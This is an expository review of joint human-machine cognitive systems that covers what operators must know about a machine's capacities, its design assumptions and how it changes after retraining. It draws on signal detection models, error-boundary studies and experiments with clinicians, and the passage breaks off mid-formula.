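# Joint human-machine cognitive systems and what the operator must know about the machine

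## What a joint human-machine system is and what its operator has to know

A joint cognitive system is a person and a machine working on the same task, analyzed as one system that perceives, decides and acts toward a goal. Examples are a radiologist using software that marks suspicious spots on scans and a pilot using an autopilot. The term belongs to cognitive systems engineering, a field that grew out of the study of nuclear power plants and other industrial control systems around 1980. Researchers in the field assume that the system's performance depends on how well the person and machine work together, as well as on how good each is alone.

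The fit between human and machine depends on many things, from screen layout to the time available to act. It also depends on what the operator, the person who works with the machine and is responsible for the result, knows about the machine. This knowledge is harder to get when the machine has learned its task from data, because its makers may retrain it next month and it may then make mistakes in different situations.

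### Why the pair is the unit

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods introduced cognitive systems engineering in a 1983 paper, republished in 1999. *Cognitive systems engineering* (Hollnagel and Woods, 1999) describes a cognitive system as an adaptive system that uses knowledge of itself and its environment to plan and modify what it does. People clearly fit this description. Flach (2017), in *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'*, quotes a passage in which Hollnagel and Woods say that machines are cognitive systems "potentially if not actually" and that the man-machine system as a whole is definitely one.

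Their 2005 book, *Joint Cognitive Systems*, instead defines a cognitive system as one that can change what it does in the light of experience to reach "anti-entropic ends" (quoted in Bade, 2008, *Cognitive systems*), which means keeping a process in order when it would otherwise drift. According to *Understanding Cognitive Work* (Sanderson, 2017), the book describes a joint system as one cognitive system combined with another, or with an object or rule that it uses in the work. *Cognitive Systems Engineering* (Baxter, 2011) explains that a lone person is not a joint system but a person using an artefact is, and that the analyst draws the boundary to suit the purpose of the system and of the analysis. Although the definition of a joint system is very broad, in practice the field concentrates on cases where the artefact is partly unpredictable, takes more than a simple action to operate, or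 involves a process that runs at its own pace.

A program that its makers retrain every few months is hard to classify under the 2005 wording, because people change it rather than it changing itself with experience. The operator may not be one of those people.

The motive for this work was practical, and Baxter traces it to the spread of computers in the 1970s, to failures such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and to models that treated people as fairly simple processors of information. *Design of joint systems* acknowledges that the idea of people and their technology as a functional unity was not new. Hollnagel and Woods added the demand that designers start from the human and machine as a single system and evaluate them that way.

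Separate scores for a person and a machine do not determine how well they will perform together. In an invented example of 100 cases, the machine gets 90 right, the person working alone gets 80 right, and they never err on the same case. A person who always follows the machine gets 90 right. A person who knows exactly when to follow it gets all 100 right. A person who follows it on its ten errors and overrules it on the twenty cases where their own judgement is wrong gets 70 right, which is worse than either alone.

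Flach goes further and holds that the abilities of the whole system are emergent and can't be found in any component. The arithmetic rests on a weaker assumption, that someone must decide in each case whose answer to use.

### Woods's computer consultant

Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, imagines a computer consultant, a stand-alone expert program whose makers judge it by whether its answers are usually correct. The user starts the program, which controls which data are collected, and the user collects them. The program then outputs a solution. The user may be able to ask for an explanation, which tends to be a justification of that solution. The user then either acts on the solution or overrides it.

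The makers have automated the reasoning and left the user to collect the data and carry out the decision. In Woods's analysis, this makes the user an interface between the machine and its environment. The machine controls the exchange, an arrangement that earlier human factors studies had linked to worse performance by users and by whole systems. When users ignore the machine's advice, the makers tend to find fault with the users. Woods cites one proposal to let physicians enter the facts they considered important even if the program made no use of them. He interprets users' reluctance to take advice as a symptom of bad coupling between person and machine.

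The solution can be hard to identify. Programs of this type usually list possible diagnoses with a likelihood beside each. The user may not know whether to act on the likeliest or on a less likely one that would be far more dangerous to miss, or what to do if several likelihoods are high or none are. The numbers can also mislead, because they usually support only a ranking, while the display often presents them as if equal gaps between numbers meant equal differences in likelihood.

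Woods also describes a responsibility/authority double-bind. The user is responsible for the outcome and has the authority in principle to overrule the machine, but in practice can only accept or reject its answer. Someone who refers a problem to a human specialist, by contrast, generally hands over authority and responsibility together. Woods sees a great danger that users will either reject everything, finding or inventing grounds to call the machine unreliable, or accept everything, because the consequences of a wrong override would be too serious for them. Users who accept everything have given up the decision but are still responsible for it. Woods points to earlier reports of the double-bind among users of simpler decision aids and in automated control.

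The user can sometimes check the machine's answer by working one out independently and comparing the two, but that means doing the whole job twice. It also has the human duplicate the machine's work when a different kind of contribution might be more useful. Woods quotes an account of an experienced chip designer whose layout program finishes all but five wires. The designer has to complete them without knowing why the program put anything where it did, and so must think the problem through from the beginning.

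A great deal therefore depends on the filtering, but Woods wrote that very little was known about how well people can tell a machine's right answers from its wrong ones. He suggested that a user might go by the look of an answer or by experience of the situations in which the machine usually fails. He also worried that users who no longer practised the work would lose the expertise that filtering requires.

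Woods proposed instead a machine that helps the user reach a decision. He drew on studies of people who took computer problems to human advisers. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser took control, asked for particular facts and delivered a solution, often to a related problem rather than the one the person had. In the better sessions, the two shared control and worked mainly on identifying the problem. Woods wanted machines to warn of side effects or criticise the user's own plan, and he wanted designers to aim for a human and machine that together do better than either could alone.

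The consultant is a thought experiment, and Woods left readers to decide how closely the real programs of 1985 resembled it. His prediction that the pair would probably do no better than the machine alone, and perhaps worse, also relies on mathematical models of a machine and a person deciding one after the other, including one he built with Sorkin. The concern is still current. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, cites randomised studies which indicate that a strong model does not necessarily improve physicians' decisions, and concludes that designers should evaluate clinician and AI as one system. Greengrass also proposes a framework, but its hypotheses have yet to be tested, so the paper is stronger evidence that the problem persists than that anyone has solved it.

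### Capacities and design assumptions

A user who has to filter a machine's answers needs two sorts of knowledge, and it is easy to run them together.

A machine's capacities are what it can do, how reliably it does it, and where it fails. A basic spell-checker catches "teh" every time but misses "form" when the writer meant "from". After a week of using one, a writer knows this and rereads for wrong words that are spelled correctly.

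Design assumptions are the conditions that the designers expected to hold when the machine is used. The makers of a household smoke alarm assume that the owner will fix it to a ceiling away from the cooker, keep it powered, and sleep within earshot. These assumptions are separate from how well the sensor detects smoke.

A machine can be good at its task and still fail. Suppose a navigation unit for cars correctly finds the quickest route to a warehouse, but the driver is driving a lorry four metres high and the route runs under a bridge with three and a half metres of clearance. Faster or more accurate route-finding would not help. The driver needs to know that the unit was designed for cars.

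Assumptions of this kind concern the inputs, the surroundings, the user's behaviour and how often targets occur. The last is easy to miss. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a detector catches 90 of every 100 targets and raises a false alarm on 5 of every 100 harmless items. If half of all items are targets, about 95 in 100 alarms are real. If only one item in a thousand is a target, fewer than 2 in 100 alarms are real, even though the detector is just as good at telling targets from harmless items. An operator who learned to trust its alarms in a trial full of targets would therefore trust them far too much in a job where targets are rare.

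Designers' assumptions about the operator were already a theme before Woods wrote. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described designers of process plants who thought the operator unreliable, automated what they could, and left the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including watching the automatic system in case it went wrong. Such a design assumes that someone will be watching, but Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Her deeper objection was that when a computer decides faster than a person, and on more variables, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, which she called "an impossible task".

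The founding texts raise the same concern. Hollnagel and Woods observe that operators work with a model of the machine, and that the machine embodies an image of the operator, which its designer has to match to real people. In a passage of their 2005 book that Bade highlights, they warn that designers and users may have completely different ideas of how an artefact works and how to use it. Jens Rasmussen, a control engineer whom Flach quotes, thought the designer had to predict which strategy an operator would choose in reaching a decision. If the prediction was wrong, the operator could be worse off with the new support than without it.

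The line between a machine's capacities and its assumptions isn't sharp, and a navigation unit that doesn't account for bridge heights could fairly be said to lack a capacity. The distinction is still useful because operators can learn a machine's capacities fairly well from experience, but somebody usually has to tell them its assumptions. Operators discover a spell-checker's weakness within days of ordinary use because the errors keep coming. An assumption that holds every day produces no errors, so operators have no chance to notice it until it fails.

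### What changes when the machine learns

Developers train a learning system by collecting examples, typically labeled with the right answers, and adjusting the program until its outputs mostly match those answers, rather than by writing out its decision rules. The program's target set is the kinds of object or event it has learned to find, such as knives and pistols for a baggage scanner. Retraining means training the program again on new data or new targets and putting the new version to work. For example, an airport might retrain its scanner to find lithium batteries as well. Adding targets can also bring a role shift, a change in which parts of the task the operator does. In this example, the screener who used to search for batteries now checks the scanner's battery alarms.

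A machine's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, write it as a function f: (x, h(x)) → {T, F}, where x is an input, h(x) is the machine's output, and the value is T when that output is the correct action. The decision boundary, by contrast, separates the inputs the machine labels one way from those it labels the other. The operator's mental model is a picture of what the machine does and where it errs. In its simplest form it is a function m: x′ → {T, F}, which marks the inputs on which the operator trusts the machine. Here x′ stands for the features the operator can see, which may not be the ones the machine uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient never takes the prescribed tablets, while the program has the latest laboratory results and no record of the tablets.

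Where m and f disagree, the operator follows bad advice or rejects good advice. Some error boundaries are harder to learn than others. "Wrong on young patients with low blood pressure" is short enough to remember. Adding "and on old patients with high blood pressure" makes the rule harder to remember. A boundary is also harder to learn if the machine errs on only nine in ten of the patients who fit the description, since the tenth looks like a counterexample. Bansal and colleagues call this stochasticity. It can come partly from the mismatch in features, because two patients who differ for the program may look identical to the doctor.

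Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learned from and the data it receives in use. For example, a hospital might buy a program trained on another hospital's patients, who were generally younger. The developers assumed that future patients would resemble past ones. This design assumption about inputs fails at the new hospital, and the screen may not show the failure.

An operator can look up most of this for a simple, fixed machine. A thermostat's specification gives the temperature at which it switches and the margin of error. A learning system has no such specification, because its developers did not choose its limits and have to find them by testing. Test results apply only to cases like those tested. Even a sound figure of 95 per cent accuracy gives only the number of errors to expect, while a filter depends on knowing where they occur. The difference between fixed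 and learning systems is one of degree, since fixed programs can be opaque too, as the chip designer with the five wires found. A machine-written explanation does not solve the problem either. Greengrass points out that when a separate process generates the explanation of an opaque model's output, the explanation may not match the computation behind that output and also needs checking.

The machine's limits can also change, so an update that makes it more accurate overall can make an operator's true beliefs about it false. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor whose program predicts which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The program is right 95 per cent of the time, and over a year the doctor learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version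 that is right 98 per cent of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. In a thousand patients, the number of errors falls from 50 to 20, but some of those 20 are now in predictions the doctor has stopped checking, and she has no means of knowing this.

A compatible update avoids this, because the new version makes no errors on cases the old version got right. If h₁ is the old version, h₂ is the new one, and A(x, u) means that u is the right action for input x, then A(x, h₁(x)) must imply A(x, h₂(x)) for every x. Bansal and colleagues also define a looser, local form, which applies only to the inputs on which a particular user trusted the old version. Ordinary training guarantees neither form, because it penalises the distance between the machine's outputs and the right answers and doesn't take the old version into account.

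### The question and the evidence for it

It is unclear how much a pair's performance depends on the operator knowing the machine's capacities and its designers' assumptions, or how much of that knowledge still holds after retraining. Knowledge could matter less than the examples so far suggest, because an operator may know precisely where a machine errs and still lack the time, skill or real authority to do anything about it, as Bainbridge and Woods feared. There is also less research than one would expect on such an old question. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still finds little earlier work that compares different patterns of AI error.

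Different kinds of evidence are useful for different things. Mathematical models of the combined system show what follows if operators behave in a stated way, but not whether they do. Experiments with a machine that stays the same can vary what people know about it and measure the effect, and experiments that retrain the machine partway through can detect when a person's mental model becomes outdated. Both tend to use short, artificial tasks to keep conditions controlled. Sanderson, following Woods, holds that people, tools and the demands of the work are so entangled that evidence should come from qualified people facing authentic problems with representative tools. A laboratory game played by paid volunteers falls well short of that standard. Observation of systems at work meets it more often, but several things change at once and nobody can say for certain which one mattered. Accident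 reports can trace a failed assumption in great detail, but they omit the days when the same assumption failed and no accident followed. Interviews record what operators want to know and rules record what lawmakers think operators should know, but neither measures whether the knowledge improves the result.

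## What models of the combined system predict

A model of a joint system predicts how well a person and a machine would perform together, given their separate abilities and an assumed rule for combining their answers. If the modeller then changes only what the operator believes about the machine, the change in predicted performance is the effect of that belief.

### A detector and then a person

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an arrangement common in cockpits, power-plant control rooms and automated factories. An automatic monitor tracks a process and raises an alarm when its data suggest a problem. A person then examines the data, confirms or rejects the alarm, and acts. The monitor and the person both work from noisy information, and they share some of the noise.

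They used signal detection theory, which separates two properties of any detector. Sensitivity is how well it distinguishes targets from everything else, and the response criterion is how much evidence it needs before it reports a target. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of targets it catches, F is the share of harmless cases on which it raises an alarm, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The hypothetical detector from the earlier example, with H at 90 per cent and F at 5 per cent, has a d′ of about 2.9. If its makers lowered the criterion until it caught 99 per cent of targets, F would rise to about 27 per cent and d′ would not change.

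Designers usually set the criterion to give the machine alone the best balance of hits and false alarms, but Sorkin and Woods (1985) found that this setting is not the best for the machine and operator together. A lower criterion might suit the pair better because, when a person checks each alarm, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary check instead of a wrong action. But an alarm that sounds at almost everything gives the checker very little information. Woods reports from these models that the machine's evidence quickly loses value once its criterion is strongly biased for or against alarms, however sensitive the machine is. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) summarises another of the 1985 results, that the pair may outperform the person alone only when false alarms are fairly rare.

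The pair can also do worse than the machine alone. Suppose a baggage scanner detects 90 per cent of targets and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of harmless bags. It checks 10,000 bags, 1,000 of which hold a target, so it raises 900 true alarms and 450 false ones and misses 100 targets. A screener looks only at the alarmed bags and judges each one from scratch, recognising 70 per cent of the targets and clearing 80 per cent of the harmless bags. The screener confirms 630 true alarms and 90 false ones. The pair makes fewer mistakes than the scanner (460 against 550), but it misses 370 targets where the scanner missed 100. If a miss does as much harm as five false alarms, the total harm is equivalent to 950 false alarms for the scanner alone and 1,940 for the pair.

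This screener has disregarded the alarm, even though two in three alarmed bags hold a target. A harmless bag is about 2.7 times as likely as a target to look harmless to the screener (80 per cent against 30). With odds of two to one on a target, and a miss counted as five times as bad as a false alarm, that ratio would have to exceed ten to justify clearing the bag. So this screener should accept every alarm, though a much more accurate one should overrule some. Woods argues more generally that people do better to treat the machine's output as evidence or testimony, to weigh with whatever else they know, than as a solution to accept or reject.

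Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the weighing as a formula, for an operator who looks at every case whether or not the alarm sounds. Let β be how many times likelier an observation must be to come from a target than from a harmless case before the operator should call it a target. After an alarm, the best value is

β = U × (1 − p)/p × F/H

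where U is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, and p is the frequency of targets. When the machine stays silent, the last term becomes (1 − F)/(1 − H). For the scanner, β comes to 0.1 after an alarm and about 17 after silence.

H and F describe the machine's capacities, the target frequency p is very often a design assumption, and U comes from the job. Meyer and Kuchar point out that the proper gap between the two criteria depends only on the machine's diagnostic properties, not on the operator's skill or the consequences of errors. An operator who misjudges the machine therefore sets the wrong gap, while one who misjudges the frequency of targets shifts both criteria in the same direction. The pair performs more like the person alone if the gap is too small, and more like the machine alone if it is too large. Trusting the machine too much does more harm when the machine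 is poor, and trusting it too little does more harm when it is good.

How much the operator's knowledge of the machine adds depends on how evenly the two are matched. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe several rules an operator might follow, some very crude. The table gives the pair's d′ under four of them. The coin-flip figures assume that neither the operator nor the machine leans toward yes or no. The two bottom rows show the best the pair could achieve.

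| Rule | What the operator has to know | Machine 2, person 1 | Both 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle disagreements by coin flip | Nothing | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Let the better one decide | Which of the two is better | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Use one criterion after an alarm and another after silence | H, F and p | 2.06 | 1.30 |
| Weigh the strength of the machine's evidence | How sensitive each is, from a machine that reports more than yes or no | 2.24 | 1.41 |

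When the machine is much better than the person, nearly all the benefit comes from knowing which of the two to follow. That raises the pair's d′ from 1.45 to 2.00, and all the finer knowledge adds only 0.06 as long as the machine answers yes or no. When the two are equally good, knowing which to follow doesn't help, but the finer knowledge raises d′ from 1.00 to 1.30. That is a rise from about 69 to 74 per cent of cases right, if half the cases are targets and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Even this gain is optimistic, because Meyer and Kuchar assume that the person and the machine see independent information, whereas they expect some overlap in practice, which would shrink the gain.

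### When targets are rarer than the designers assumed

The scanner's designers expected one bag in ten to hold a target, and at that frequency 67 per cent of its alarms are true. At an airport where one bag in a hundred holds a target, the scanner gives 90 true alarms and 495 false ones for every 10,000 bags, so 15 per cent of its alarms are true.

The same screener, still believing the design-time frequency, accepts every alarm. On the earlier scale of costs, this totals 545 units, more than switching off the scanner and clearing every bag (500). For a screener who knows the true frequency, β after an alarm has risen from 0.1 to 1.1. A look that suggests "harmless" is now reason enough to clear the bag, which lowers the total to 284. The screener's own look should therefore go from having no weight at the first frequency to deciding the outcome at the second, even though the person's eyesight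 and the machine are the same in both places.

The two situations look the same on the screen, so whether the screener finds out depends on what happens after an alarm. If someone opens every bag that sets off an alarm, the screener will find out after a day or two of harmless bags. If no one ever establishes whether most alarms were right, it could take a very long time.

An operator can also learn that most alarms are false without knowing why. Wickens and Colcombe note that in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of converging aircraft, well over half of alarms may be false, and that operators who meet many false alarms can start to ignore the machine, which is called the cry-wolf effect. An operator who decides that the machine is simply bad will also trust it less when it raises no alarm. That would be a mistake at the second airport, where only about 1 in 1,000 bags that raise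 no alarm holds a target, compared with about 12 in 1,000 at the design frequency. An operator who knows that targets are rare there will doubt the alarms more, but will be more confident that a bag that raises no alarm is clear.

The example is simpler than most real moves because H and F stay the same while p changes. With a learning system, distribution shift can change all three at once.

### What it is worth to know where the machine errs

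Knowing where the machine errs can be worth much more to the operator than knowing only how often it errs. The payoffs that Bansal and colleagues devised for an experimental game make the difference easy to compute. In the game, the machine suggests a label for each object, and the operator can accept it or do the task without the machine. Accepting earns 4 cents if the label is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong. Doing the task without the machine always gives the right answer, but the effort cancels the reward, for a net of 0.

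The machine is right 80 per cent of the time. An operator who knows only this figure earns an average of 0 cents per object, whether they always accept the machine's label (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0) or never accept it. An operator who knows exactly which labels are wrong accepts the other 80 per cent and earns an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object.

Suppose the operator isn't certain that an object's label is right but can estimate the probability, q, that it is. Accepting the label is worth 4q − 16(1 − q), or 20q − 16, which is above zero only when q exceeds 0.8. The operator should therefore accept the label above that threshold and otherwise do the task.

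Partial knowledge gives results in between, which depend on what the operator gets wrong. Suppose the machine mislabels small circles, which make up a fifth of the objects, and nothing else. Bansal and colleagues call an operator's mental model over-generalised if it extends the error to all small shapes, and over-fitted if it covers only some of the small circles, such as the red ones. If small shapes are 40 per cent of the objects, the over-generalising operator accepts 60 per cent of the labels, all of them right, and earns an average of 2.4 cents per object. If half the small circles are red, the over-fitting operator accepts 90 per cent of the labels, including 10 wrong ones in every hundred objects, and earns an average of 1.6 cents. A needless refusal gives up 4 cents, while an unrecognised error costs 16. The operator also loses 16 cents for each new error that a retrained machine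 makes where the operator has stopped checking.

Some of the 3.2 cents may be impossible for any operator to earn. If the machine errs on nine in ten small circles, and its remaining errors are scattered among the other objects so that it is still right 80 per cent of the time, an operator who sees only size and shape can earn at most 2.8 cents, even with unlimited practice. Earning the rest would require a better display or a different machine.

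Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, generalise the rule. Take the reward for a right decision as one unit, k as the penalty for a wrong one, a as the operator's chance of being right without the machine, and λ as the cost of the effort. Accepting is worth q − k(1 − q) and doing the task is worth a − k(1 − a) − λ, so the operator should accept when

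q ≥ a − λ/(1 + k).

With a = 1, λ = 1 and k = 4, this gives the same 80 per cent threshold as the game. An operator who is right only nine times in ten should accept at 70 per cent. So operators also need to know something about their own reliability, which they can misjudge even if they judge the machine correctly.

Under the rule, the machine's accuracy matters only on the cases the operator accepts, and Bansal and colleagues showed that a less accurate machine can therefore make a better partner. They trained classifiers to maximise the pair's expected payoff instead of accuracy, using the formula to model the human. On hospital records used to predict deaths, this lowered a simple classifier's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and raised the expected payoff from 0.694 to 0.760. But the rule needs an accurate q, and the expected payoff relies on the machine's stated confidence for it.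 When they scored the same decisions by what had happened to the patients, the payoff fell from 0.800 to 0.765. They found similar mismatches on other data, and an exhaustive search for the best classifier did not remove them.

### When an operator knows enough

Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, propose a test for whether an operator knows enough about a machine, since nobody knows everything a complex machine might do. The operator's knowledge is sound if everything they take to be known, including whatever they infer, is true. It is adequate if it is sound and the operator also knows whenever the system is in an unacceptable state. An operator can meet both conditions while knowing very little else about the machine. Writing Kφ for "the operator knows φ", soundness means that Kφ implies φ, and adequacy adds that "the state is unacceptable"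 implies K("the state is unacceptable").

Models of the combined system represent the operator's knowledge in layers. The first is what the display shows, the second is what a competent person sees at once from it (such as that 70 is more than 40), and the third is what follows from a fixed stock of rules learned in training. The operator applies those rules only once and can't chain them, so the model does not require a perfect logician. An operator in this model could not work out from first principles during a shift how the rarity of targets affects the share of alarms that are false. Someone would have to supply a rule such as "at this gate most alarms are false".

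If two states give the operator exactly the same information, and one is acceptable while the other is not, then no knowledge can be both sound and adequate. More training or a longer manual won't help. Moses and Shamo imagine an aircraft designer who cuts costs by giving the pilot a single "wheels up" light. The light is off both when the wheels are locked down and while they are still moving, so the pilot can't know that it is safe to land.

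Moses and Shamo's main case is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator corrected the treatment data so quickly that the machine never registered the change. The screen showed the new values and indicated that the machine was ready to treat, just as it would have after a successful correction, but the patient received a dose based on the old values. Moses and Shamo prove that no operator of this design could have had adequate knowledge, and that showing whether the machine had processed the correction would fix this in their model.

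A learning system does worse on this test than the Therac-25, which was a fixed program with a bug. Suppose a classifier advises a doctor and every wrong prediction counts as a bad state. If two patients look identical to the doctor but the same prediction is right for one and wrong for the other, the doctor's knowledge can't be adequate. Any machine will fail in the same way if the features its operator can see don't determine when it makes errors.

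That standard is too strict to be much use. With yes-or-no answers, an operator who met it could reverse every wrong answer, and the pair would never err. Under a more reasonable version, which borrows from the payoff rule, a state is bad when the machine is right in fewer than 80 per cent of the cases that look the same to the operator. Cases that look alike then share a status, and a rule such as "don't accept on small circles" may be all the operator needs.

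However, the rule may stop being true without the screen showing it. The screen can look the same whether one case in ten is a target or one in a hundred, and the same before and after the machine is retrained. The look-alike problem then recurs with the rule itself, because the operator can't tell two situations apart and the rule is sound in only one of them. The remedy for the Therac-25 suggests showing the operator what is missing, which here is the version that is running and the conditions its makers tested it for. A version number alone would not be enough, because the operator also needs a rule for that version.

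### What the models leave out

Workload is the most obvious gap in these models. Sorkin and Woods expected large gains from adjusting the machine's criterion to the operator's workload, but Meyer and Kuchar leave workload out of their calculations and acknowledge that including it could change whether an aid seems worthwhile. An aid that saves effort may be worth having even if it doesn't improve detection, and an aid that does improve detection may take too much attention. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on a target while watching for conflicts with other aircraft, helped by an imperfect alert. When the alert became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with it less but did better at the cursor task, a benefit that a model counting only detections would leave out.

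The models also leave out time. Moses and Shamo assume that the operator draws every available conclusion the instant the display changes, which they call a simplification. The formulas omit fatigue, so an operator with a d′ of 1 at the start of a shift still has a d′ of 1 at the end.

The older models also treat the operator's skill as fixed from year to year. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) lets it vary. In its model, the precision of a check is the sum of baseline evidence, the human's capability multiplied by the number of inspection steps, and the automated checker's contribution, which drops when the checker fails. With invented values of 1 for baseline evidence, 3 for the human contribution, 12 for the machine contribution and 1 for the size of the error, and with false alarms held at 5 per cent, the human and machine together miss about 1 per cent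 of errors. If the human contribution falls to zero, they miss 2.5 per cent, a change few people would notice. If the machine stops contributing, the skilled person misses 36 per cent of errors and the unskilled person misses 74 per cent.

Most of these calculations also assume that the operator knows H, F, p and q. Real operators have to be told these figures or learn them on the job, and learning them is slow even for someone with a perfect memory. Suppose the machine is right for 80 per cent of elderly patients, and a doctor has seen its prediction and the outcome for 50 of them. Chance alone can shift the accuracy the doctor observes by about 11 percentage points either way, so 50 cases are too few to distinguish a machine worth accepting from one that is right only 70 per cent of the time.

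## Experiments with a machine that stays the same

Experimenters can keep a machine fixed and vary what its users see, practise or hear about it. This lets them test whether people learn how often the machine errs and on which cases, and whether knowing this helps. Few studies do all of this. Most record what people do with a machine whose limits nobody has explained, so the reader has to infer what an explanation would have changed.

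### Technicians off the expected path

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians using a real program much like the computer consultant Woods had imagined in 1985. The program was an expert system, which reasons from rules based on specialists' knowledge, and the technicians used it to diagnose faults in electromechanical equipment. They varied in experience and in familiarity with the program, and the faults varied in difficulty.

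As in Woods's thought experiment, the program chose the questions and the technician gathered the data until the program could identify the fault. This design assumes that the technician will understand each request as the program's makers meant it, carry it out correctly, and encounter nothing that the program has no question about.

Real sessions often broke those assumptions. Technicians ran into situations the program couldn't handle and special conditions that changed what a reading meant. They had to fill in details missing from some instructions using their own knowledge, and recover when something had gone wrong earlier in the session. In an invented example, the program prompts for the voltage at a connector and the technician probes the wrong pin. Every later question is then based on that reading, and only the technician can notice that the questions have stopped making sense.

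Technicians who passively followed the program's instructions, much as its makers imagined users would, spent longer on unproductive lines of enquiry and reached more dead ends than those who took an active part. The active technicians formed their own ideas about the fault and judged whether the program was on a sensible track.

However, nobody assigned the technicians to be active or passive, so the active ones may have known the equipment better. A technician who understands the equipment can recognize an absurd line of questioning without knowing the program's rules. The study is therefore weak evidence that knowing the machine's limits improves diagnosis. It is better evidence about the design assumption, because even a few sessions can show that an assumed role can fail.

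### Nurses and a misleading prediction

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) studied the same question with a much larger group and a machine that made predictions, in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to judge which patients were heading for an emergency. Each participant worked through ten cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). A good judge would give high ratings to patients about to need urgent care and low ratings to the others.

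Every case came with a chart of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the condition, participants saw the chart alone, with a percentage prediction that the patient would soon need emergency care, with annotations marking relevant data, or with both. The researchers chose cases on which the algorithm ranged from right to badly misleading.

Accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50 to 60 per cent. When the algorithm was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100 per cent. The fall could exceed 100 per cent because the researchers measured each change in concern against how well nurses separated emergency from non-emergency patients without AI. If nurses on their own gave emergencies an average concern rating of 7 and other patients an average of 4, a prediction that raised their concern about a stable patient from 4 to 7 would count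 as a 100 per cent loss, because that patient would now worry them as much as a typical emergency.

The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses found easy, so a nurse who knew when to ignore it could have done better than either nurses or the algorithm alone. But *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, an AI Frontiers article about the study, reports that nurses consistently misclassified those same cases when shown a misleading prediction.

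An average would have hidden most of this. As a rough illustration, suppose every good prediction improves performance by 55 per cent and every misleading one reduces it by 100 per cent. If one test case in ten is misleading, performance improves by about 40 per cent on average, and a hospital might reasonably buy the system. The average stays positive until more than a third of the cases are misleading. It therefore depends heavily on the mix of cases the testers chose, and their choice assumes something about where the system will be used. A hospital with a different mix could get a different average with the same nurses and algorithm.

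Morey and colleagues therefore want testers to measure people and machine together, on cases that include good, mediocre and poor machine performance. A hospital can then reweight the separate results for a new ward, which it couldn't do with a single average. It can also see how poorly people and machine perform together when the machine fails, which matters more than the average if one missed emergency can kill someone.

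The annotations had very little effect, although they directed attention to data that sometimes contradicted the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo told Ohio State University that it "swept everything else away". The first item on his group's preliminary list of design principles is that a machine should convey how it is misaligned with the world, even when it cannot detect the misalignment itself. That is hard for any display to do, and the nurses' indifference to contrary data suggests that putting the evidence on the screen won't be enough.

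The large number of participants gives a precise estimate of how people reacted to these ten cases, but with so few cases, it is a much less reliable guide to how they would react to others. Most participants were undergraduates, and twelve licensed nurses are too few for a firm comparison between experienced staff and students, though the analysis did account for differences in clinical experience. Participants also rated their concern, which is different from deciding to call a doctor. For the question of what operators need to know, the largest gap is that the four conditions varied the help on the screen and did not include a group taught where the algorithm fails. The experiment shows how much a misleading prediction can damage capable people's judgment, but not how much of that damage a warning would have prevented.

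### Learning the errors from practice

Bansal and colleagues devised their labelling game to test whether people can learn a machine's error boundary by using the machine. In *Beyond Accuracy*, online workers played repeated rounds with feedback on the results. The objects had a few visible features, and the machine's errors followed a pattern in those features. The researchers varied how complicated the pattern was and how consistently the errors followed it.

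Players did better when a short rule described all the machine's errors than when the description required several conditions. They also did better when the machine erred every time the rule applied. Additional visible features made the task harder because each one was another place to look for the pattern. A machine with simple mistakes is therefore easier to work with than an equally accurate machine with more complex ones.

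When the machine's errors are inconsistent, a player can easily see a counterexample early. If the machine mislabels nine in ten small circles, a player has a 41 per cent chance of seeing at least one labelled correctly among the first five. That player has to decide whether the rule is wrong, too broad, or right with exceptions, and may well drop a rule worth keeping.

The game in *Beyond Accuracy* gives people an unusually good chance to learn, because feedback is immediate and the errors follow a pattern. A doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a prediction was right, or never find out. The paper is good evidence that the shape of the error boundary affects learning, but people on a real ward will probably learn more slowly than the players did.

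People can be slow to learn even a single number, such as a machine's accuracy. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted its answers to give it a fixed accuracy on each task. Participants completed ten trials of each task, 7,200 in all. On every trial they saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future.

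The researchers compared these reports with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. For a machine that is simply right or wrong, the benchmark is

p = (S × p₀ + c)/(S + c + f)

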